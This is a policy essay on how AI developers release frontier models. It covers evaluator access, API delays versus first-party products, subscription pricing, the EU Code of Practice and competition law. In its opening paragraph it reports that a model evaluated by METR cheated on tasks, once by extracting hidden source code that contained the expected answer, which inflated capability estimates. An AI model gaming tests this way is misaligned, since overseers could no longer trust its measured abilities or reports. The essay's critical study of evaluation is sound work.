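METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why full logs matter. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable, but an evaluator who saw only the final answers might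 have published the largest one without suspecting a problem.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

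METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, though AI companies give it access and tokens. It labels each one as a partnership or as having no company involvement. The three listed without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. All the listed evaluations of closed models were partnerships, and the list has none between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR may have had its own reasons for skipping the models in between, including GPT-5.3-Codex.

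The UK and US governments have institutes that test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that now works mainly on the science of evaluation. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. A government institute is better placed than a non-profit to insist on access. But it may have to keep secret what it learns about hacking or weapons, so the public could learn less from its tests than from METR's.

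ARC Prize has stricter publication rules. Under its testing policy, it publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the public release, and sponsors, which include AI companies, can't delay or change them. It also requires zero data retention so that developers don't keep its secret questions. This conflicts with Anthropic's original requirement to store Fable 5 users' data for 30 days. ARC Prize lists Fable 5 scores on two older tests but none on ARC-AGI-3, so the conflict didn't prevent all testing. Developers need records to catch misuse, but evaluators with secret tests need their questions not to be stored, so the two sides should agree on data retention before a launch.

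Other outsiders get early access mainly to find faults or to prepare their own products. OpenAI says outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, tested GPT-5.5 before release. Red-teamers usually report to the developer, which decides what to include in the system card. OpenAI also published favourable comments from several of its nearly 200 early-access partners, but its launch post doesn't give the terms on which they could publish criticism.

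Anthropic does something similar with customers. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), four companies describe testing Claude Opus 4.6 for a few days before its release. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, scored it at 90.2% on its own legal test. The team at bolt.new, which makes a tool for building apps, avoided sharing first impressions so that members wouldn't influence one another. The testers were careful, but they wanted to know whether the model was ready for their products, and none of the tests they describe looked for misuse.

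Anthropic also says that early testers help shape the version it releases. This is a good use of their feedback, but it means an early score may be for a model the public never gets.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that enthusiasts had got an advance look and sceptics hadn't. He called this sound marketing but often misleading. The complaint is fair for product reviews, but it applies less to fixed tests like ARC-AGI-3, because an enthusiast and a sceptic who run the same test should get similar scores.

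### API access for evaluators from the first day

Developers have good reasons to keep the number of early evaluators small. A version without safeguards is more dangerous if somebody steals it. Evaluators may also see trade secrets, and METR considers it very reasonable for developers to review reports for those. Somebody also has to pay for the tests, and at retail prices a single run of ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says third-party assessments can add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

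Testers are also hard to distinguish from attackers. Someone who measures a model's hacking ability sends hundreds of requests that look like preparations for a crime. OpenAI may respond by temporarily checking everything the account sends to its stronger GPT-5.6 models, and further risky requests can prolong the checks. Approval under Trusted Access for Cyber can reduce this friction, but an approved company with a managed workspace can't extend its access to third parties, including outside evaluators it hires.

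These reasons justify vetting evaluators, but not making vetted evaluators wait for the public API. OpenAI had already given METR API access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max while the model was otherwise available only in Codex. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, when OpenAI was still limiting the model to selected organisations. Giving access to a few dozen known evaluators with spending caps would add very little to the risk of large-scale automation.

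A developer that wants credit for a first-party stage could make the following offer on its first day:

- API access for every evaluator that meets published criteria, including some the developer has never worked with.
- A fixed version of the model for at least six months, together with the harness and instructions that the product uses.
- A mark on every answer that came from another model or that a safeguard weakened.
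- Enough free use for evaluators that can't afford the test.
- Freedom to publish within 30 days, with a review for trade secrets and dangerous details only.

The developer should also have to respond to the evaluators' findings before it opens the API to everyone. Results from the product would still be useful, because most early users will use the model there. Evaluators could also compare the same model in the developer's harness and in several others to find out how much of its good behaviour depends on Codex or Claude Code.

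### The EU Code and legal protection for testers

The EU Code of Practice already requires much of this from its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. They must normally have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

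After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide access through an API, on their own premises or in other ways. They must publish the criteria for choosing evaluators and can't train on the tests without permission.

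These duties depend on when the model reaches the market, whether or not the API is open. A release in Codex would presumably count, so a signatory couldn't use a closed API as a reason to make evaluators wait. But the Code doesn't say how many evaluators are "adequate", and the developer still chooses among the applicants. A government institute could choose them instead, which would answer much of Marcus's complaint.

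The Code's signatories also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering public safety. A developer can ask evaluators to hold back findings while it fixes a problem, but normally for no more than 30 business days. METR's agreement with OpenAI had no comparable public limit.

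Uninvited testers need protection too, since companies are unlikely to invite their harshest critics. Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to an account of her keynote by Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. In 2024 the researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. The technical one adds a promise not to suspend their accounts, with independent reviewers to decide who qualifies and an appeals process for mistakes.

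The technical promise would probably help more in everyday work. Automated safeguards can cut off a tester within minutes, long before a lawyer gets involved, and a tester suspended during a first-party stage has no other authorised way to reach the model. Criminals might claim to be researchers, but registering tests beforehand would reduce that risk, and the company could still block requests that threaten real systems.

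A company's promise binds only that company, so it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or another company from suing when a test affects its systems. Lawmakers would have to provide that protection, and they could limit it to tests on systems that the tester owns or has permission to attack.

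## Testing the commercial explanation

An API delay makes attackers, evaluators and competitors wait, so its effects alone don't show why a developer chose it. But the safety and commercial explanations predict different things about who waits, how long they wait and what price they pay.

If OpenAI delays the API for safety, we would expect the delays to be longer for more dangerous models and to end when a safeguard OpenAI has named is ready. We would also expect OpenAI to block scripted use of the new model in Codex, which carries a similar risk of automation, and to give evaluators early access. If OpenAI delays the API to sell its own product, we would expect competing coding agents to wait longest, the model to cost less in Codex than through the API, and the length of the delay to be unrelated to risk.

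| Prediction | Explanation | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous models wait longer | Safety | 27 days for a model below High, about three weeks for the first one treated as High, almost none for the first Critical one | No |
| The API opens when a named safeguard is ready | Safety | OpenAI described API safeguards for GPT-5.5 on the day it opened the API, but announced none when it opened the API to GPT-5.3-Codex | Once, roughly |
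| Scripted use in the product has to wait too | Safety | People could run Codex from scripts during the delays | No |
| Evaluators don't have to wait | Safety | METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through the API during the delay, but most evaluators had no such access | For a few |
| Competing coding agents wait longest | Commercial | GitHub's agent got GPT-5.3-Codex 15 days before the API opened | Not for GitHub |
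| The model costs less in the developer's product | Commercial | Subscriptions gave a steep discount, with or without a delay | Yes |
| The delay doesn't depend on risk | Commercial | Delays got shorter as the risk ratings rose | Partly |

The safety explanation poorly predicts how long the delays lasted. The commercial explanation does somewhat better. In its simplest form, though, it predicts that OpenAI would hold back the models customers want most, yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 reached the API with little or no delay.

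OpenAI had strong commercial and safety reasons to wait before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex outside its own products. Goldman (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding, so exclusive access should have been especially valuable. OpenAI also treated the model as High capability in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Yet on 9 February, GitHub (2026) announced that the model was rolling out in Copilot, a coding agent that competes with Codex.

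The model was available outside OpenAI's own harness within days, through GitHub Copilot, while ordinary API customers waited another two weeks. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, so its early access doesn't show that OpenAI was generous to competitors in general. OpenAI may have trusted GitHub to control its users, and administrators at companies on Copilot's business plans had to switch the model on. But GitHub's announcement doesn't mention any safety conditions that another coding company could have tried to meet.

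### What a delay earns and what it costs

Companies that make coding agents often buy access to models from OpenAI or Anthropic while competing with them to sell agents to the same programmers. During an API delay, such a company has to sell an agent that runs on an older model while its supplier advertises the new one.

The delay costs the supplier money too. Suppose a new model would add $1 million a day to the profit from the API. A seven-day delay would then cost $7 million. If each extra subscriber eventually brings in $200 of profit, the delay has to attract 35,000 extra subscribers to make up for that loss.

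Those numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why a company might delay a specialised coding model and not its main one. Customers who can't get the main model may switch to another supplier. Protecting API sales therefore explains the shrinking delays about as well as having finished building the safeguards does.

Subscriptions give heavy users a very large discount on API prices. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month, according to *The New Codex Subscription Landscape* (2026). *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 Stratechery essay by the business analyst Ben Thompson, cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan could buy $8,000 worth of Claude tokens or $14,000 worth of Codex tokens. That is 40 or 70 times the plan's price. Most subscribers presumably use much less, and API prices may be well above what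 the tokens cost to produce, so the companies don't necessarily lose the difference.

Businesses that pay for Codex by usage get a smaller discount, which can be calculated from current list prices. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's rate card lists 200 credits per million input tokens, 10 per million cached input tokens (text the servers have recently processed and can reuse) and 1,000 per million output tokens. A credit is worth 4 cents, because a million input tokens of GPT-6 Astra cost 250 credits under one kind of contract and $10 under OpenAI's dollar rates. A million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex therefore cost $8 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, the same as the basic API prices.

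The API has two extra charges, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. Customers pay $10 per million tokens to store text in the cache for 30 minutes. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the input and cache prices double and the output price rises by half. Codex doesn't charge for storing text in the cache, and Enterprise customers who sign in with ChatGPT don't pay the surcharge for long requests.

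| | Medium request | Long request |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 90,000 | 280,000 |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Price in Codex (Enterprise) | $0.196 | $0.472 |
| Price through the API | $0.216 | $0.924 |
| Extra cost of the API | 10% | 96% |

This assumes that API customers store all the new text and that the $10 charge replaces the usual $8 for input. If customers pay both charges, the gap is wider. They can halve the price by sending work in batches, but batching is of little use to a programmer waiting for an answer. Large customers may also negotiate discounts.

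OpenAI charged less for long requests in Codex than in the API, even though it released GPT-6.2 in both on the same day. A developer can use prices to favour its own product at any time, without delaying a model's API release. The price gap is good evidence that OpenAI wants people to use Codex, but weak evidence that it delays API releases for that reason. OpenAI also doesn't always favour Codex. The API prices that EconoTimes reported for the new Astra were a fifth lower than the old ones, and OpenAI cut Codex credit rates by the same proportion.

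Developers also want people in their own products because of the usage data. Thompson thinks this is a major reason for the subsidised subscriptions, since records of real work help the companies train better models. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, so it may learn more from subscribers, depending on their plans and privacy settings. Delaying API access shifts some early use of a new model to Codex, but a few extra days of data can't add much to what OpenAI collects there over a year.

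### OpenClaw and the price of using another harness

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that some people run around the clock. On 3 April 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover such outside tools, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported. OpenClaw users could still use Claude, but had to pay per token through the API or a new "extra usage" system. One customer on Anthropic's Max plan wrote in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* that this came to $25–$50 a day. That would be $750–$1,500 a month, compared with $100 or $200 for the subscription.

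Cherny blamed limited computing capacity and said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out the open-source one, according to TechDefused. Anthropic didn't respond directly to that accusation.

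Cherny's explanation is plausible, since an agent that runs around the clock uses far more of a flat-rate plan than a person does. But if capacity were the only concern, Anthropic could have set a single token limit and let subscribers use it in any harness. In May it took a step in that direction by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). How much subscribers could use Claude still depended partly on whose harness they chose.

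OpenAI saw what Willison called "an opportunity for an easy karma win" and let OpenClaw keep using its subscriptions. When Anthropic announced the separate credit in May, Sam Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex. OpenAI used its openness to win over Anthropic's annoyed customers, so that openness isn't evidence that OpenAI cares less about sales.

These policies count against the view that developers delay the API to tie programmers to their own agents. A company determined to do that would have both delayed the API and discouraged the use of other harnesses. Anthropic made other harnesses more expensive to use but sold Fable 5 through the API from its first day. OpenAI delayed the API for several models but let subscribers use them in other companies' tools.

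### The remark about Astra

Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". The full post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), is about how OpenAI's own staff used the model. Sottiaux said it had raised their productivity so much that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months. The post therefore does not amount to an admission that OpenAI kept Astra out of the API to help Codex.

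The remark shows that a developer can profit from the period when only its staff have a model. Those staff can use it to improve the company's products, chips and next model while competitors work with an older one. Liberty asks whether the developer's lead grows faster than competitors can catch up, since the developer may already be using its next model by the time they get this one.

Limiting a model to staff is also easier to justify on safety grounds than releasing it publicly in the developer's own product, so the stage that does most for safety may be the most profitable one to extend. A developer that keeps a model in-house for months shouldn't be credited with a sacrifice without evidence that it lost something by waiting.

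### Capacity, copying and other reasons to wait

OpenAI limited Astra's first release partly because computing capacity was scarce, Forlini reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). That gives some reason to start with the product, because subscribers have usage limits, while an API customer may want to send thousands of requests at once. But OpenAI can also limit API customers' use. If capacity explained the delays, a model as large as Astra should have had one of the longest.

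A developer may also fear that a competitor will copy its model through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter against distillation alongside its safety filters. The public also has a stake in preventing this copying if the model is good at hacking, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. *AI Waves 13* therefore oversimplifies when it argues that the distillation filter "protects the business, not the public".

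Even so, an API delay is a poor defence against distillation. Distillation requires many answers from the model, and a competitor can collect them through scripted subscriptions for a small fraction of the API price. Usage limits and bans on suspicious accounts would help, but they work in the API too. The delay by itself makes competitors start a few days or weeks later.

Governments can also slow a release. Forlini reports that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review under a voluntary agreement whose details aren't public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declined to explain how the review worked. So outsiders can't rule out that officials influenced the order of a particular release, although the officials had no obvious reason to prefer Codex to the API.

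The most ordinary explanation is that the API version wasn't finished. Before an API release, a developer has to set prices, write documentation and make sure the model works with customers' existing software. GPT-6.2, for example, changed how the Responses API preserves a model's reasoning, and TrustList notes that OpenAI published a guide to help customers adapt. Work like this could easily account for the eight days that API customers waited for GPT-5-Codex. It is a less convincing explanation for later delays, because by then OpenAI knew what an API release required and could have planned for it.

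### Ben Thompson's argument about Anthropic

Thompson's essay is about Anthropic, but much of it applies to any developer that sells both a model and a product. He argues that AI companies lose billions of dollars building models that competitors soon copy or match. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever deals directly with the user. The companies therefore have a strong reason to replace the software businesses that now buy their models. Data from their own products also improves the next model, which attracts more users, who produce more data.

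According to Thompson, Anthropic's safety beliefs lead it in the same direction. He says the company thinks nobody else can be trusted to build the most powerful AI, so decisions that strengthen Anthropic seem responsible to its staff. He expects it to offer more products of its own and to restrict the API "in the name of safety". He thinks its staff are sincere, and that this makes the strategy more effective and more worrying. He also accepts that Anthropic may have been right to release Mythos cautiously.

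Events since June count partly against Thompson's argument. Anthropic continued to sell its Fable models through other companies' clouds. Thompson had also complained that Anthropic gave no guarantee against eventually training on the data it had begun to keep for 30 days, and suggested that it could have stored the data with a third party. In September Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. A company looking for an excuse to collect training data probably wouldn't have offered that, though customers may have pressured Anthropic into it.

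Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off general sale for about two months, which presumably cost it revenue. Thompson's cynics would answer that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising. But by that reasoning, every costly precaution is more evidence of a commercial motive, so nothing Anthropic did could count against the commercial explanation.

Thompson's argument is stronger for Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development. In the system card, which he quotes, Anthropic says it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. That is a real safety concern, and someone who shared it might accept the limits even if they also helped Anthropic. But, as Jeremy Howard objected, Anthropic's own researchers kept access to the full model. Anthropic could have shown that its concern was about speed by also limiting its own use and publishing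 that limit.

Thompson's argument shows that a developer's sincerity is a poor reason to accept its account of an API delay, because sincere people can be mistaken about why they favour a profitable decision. Whether the safeguard works is a separate question, since neither a company's profit nor its sincerity shows whether its filter stops attackers.

### What competition law could do

As of early December 2026, no competition authority is publicly known to have investigated an API delay, and no competitor is publicly known to have complained to one about a delay. A complaint would be difficult to win because the relevant EU and US rules apply mainly to companies with a dominant position or monopoly power, and a coding company that can't get OpenAI's newest model can buy a model from Anthropic or Google.

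If an authority found that a developer was dominant, the developer's prices might be a bigger problem than the delay. Under EU law, a dominant supplier can commit a "margin squeeze" by charging competitors so much for something they need, and its own customers so little, that an equally efficient competitor couldn't make a profit. The EU's Court of Justice treated this as an abuse in its own right in TeliaSonera (2011). For the long request above, a competitor would pay $0.924 for what an Enterprise customer gets in Codex for $0.472. At list prices, the competitor would lose money matching Codex's price even if its own software cost nothing to make.

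A price-squeeze claim would be harder to win under American law. In linkLine (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a supplier that had no antitrust duty to deal with its competitors and wasn't accused of charging its own customers predatory prices. OpenAI could also point out that it lets subscribers use their subscriptions with other companies' harnesses, so some competitors don't have to pay for tokens at all.

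In 1991, an EU court rejected a safety defence from Hilti, which makes nail guns. Hilti had made it harder for customers to use other companies' nails and argued that those nails were dangerous. The court observed that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule that the nails were dangerous, and said that a dominant company should not try to eliminate products on its own initiative because it considers them unsafe. A dominant AI developer that kept its model out of other harnesses would probably need better evidence that they were unsafe than its own opinion.

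### Facts that would separate the motives

A single delay can serve both safety and commercial purposes. While OpenAI tests its API safeguards, programmers who want the new model have a reason to subscribe to Codex, whether or not anyone at OpenAI planned this. Staff in different departments may support the same date for different reasons. Reece (2026) quotes an earlier piece on Fable 5 in which Thompson saw a business decision to "cut off would-be competitors" where Anthropic's employees saw a regrettable but understandable safety decision.

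Asking developers about their motives is therefore unlikely to help much. Knowing what they did when safety and sales conflicted would be more useful.

| Fact the developer could publish | It supports the safety explanation if | It supports the commercial explanation if |
|---|---|---|
| Who got early access outside the product | Any company that met published security criteria could get in | Investors and favoured customers got in, but similar companies couldn't |
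| What the API was waiting for | The developer named the missing safeguard at launch and opened the API when it was ready | The API opened with nothing new |
| The rules for scripted use in the product | The developer limited it until the API opened | Subscribers could automate as much as before |
| Who could keep the API closed | The safety team could, even if it cost sales | The sales team chose the date |
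| How the developer advertised the product | It didn't use the delay to sell subscriptions | It promoted exclusive access or offered special discounts during the delay |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the most useful of these facts would be the terms on which GitHub got the model. If GitHub had to identify its users, watch for automated attacks and report them to OpenAI, then OpenAI had a safe way to offer the model in another company's harness, and other coding companies should have had the chance to meet the same terms. If GitHub got access because its owner had invested in OpenAI, the delay for everyone else looks much more like a commercial decision.

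A developer could also remove most of the commercial benefit by limiting the new model, during a first-party stage, to people who had subscribed before the launch. Nobody would then have a reason to buy a subscription just to get the model early. The stage would also have fewer users, which would help the developer review what it finds.
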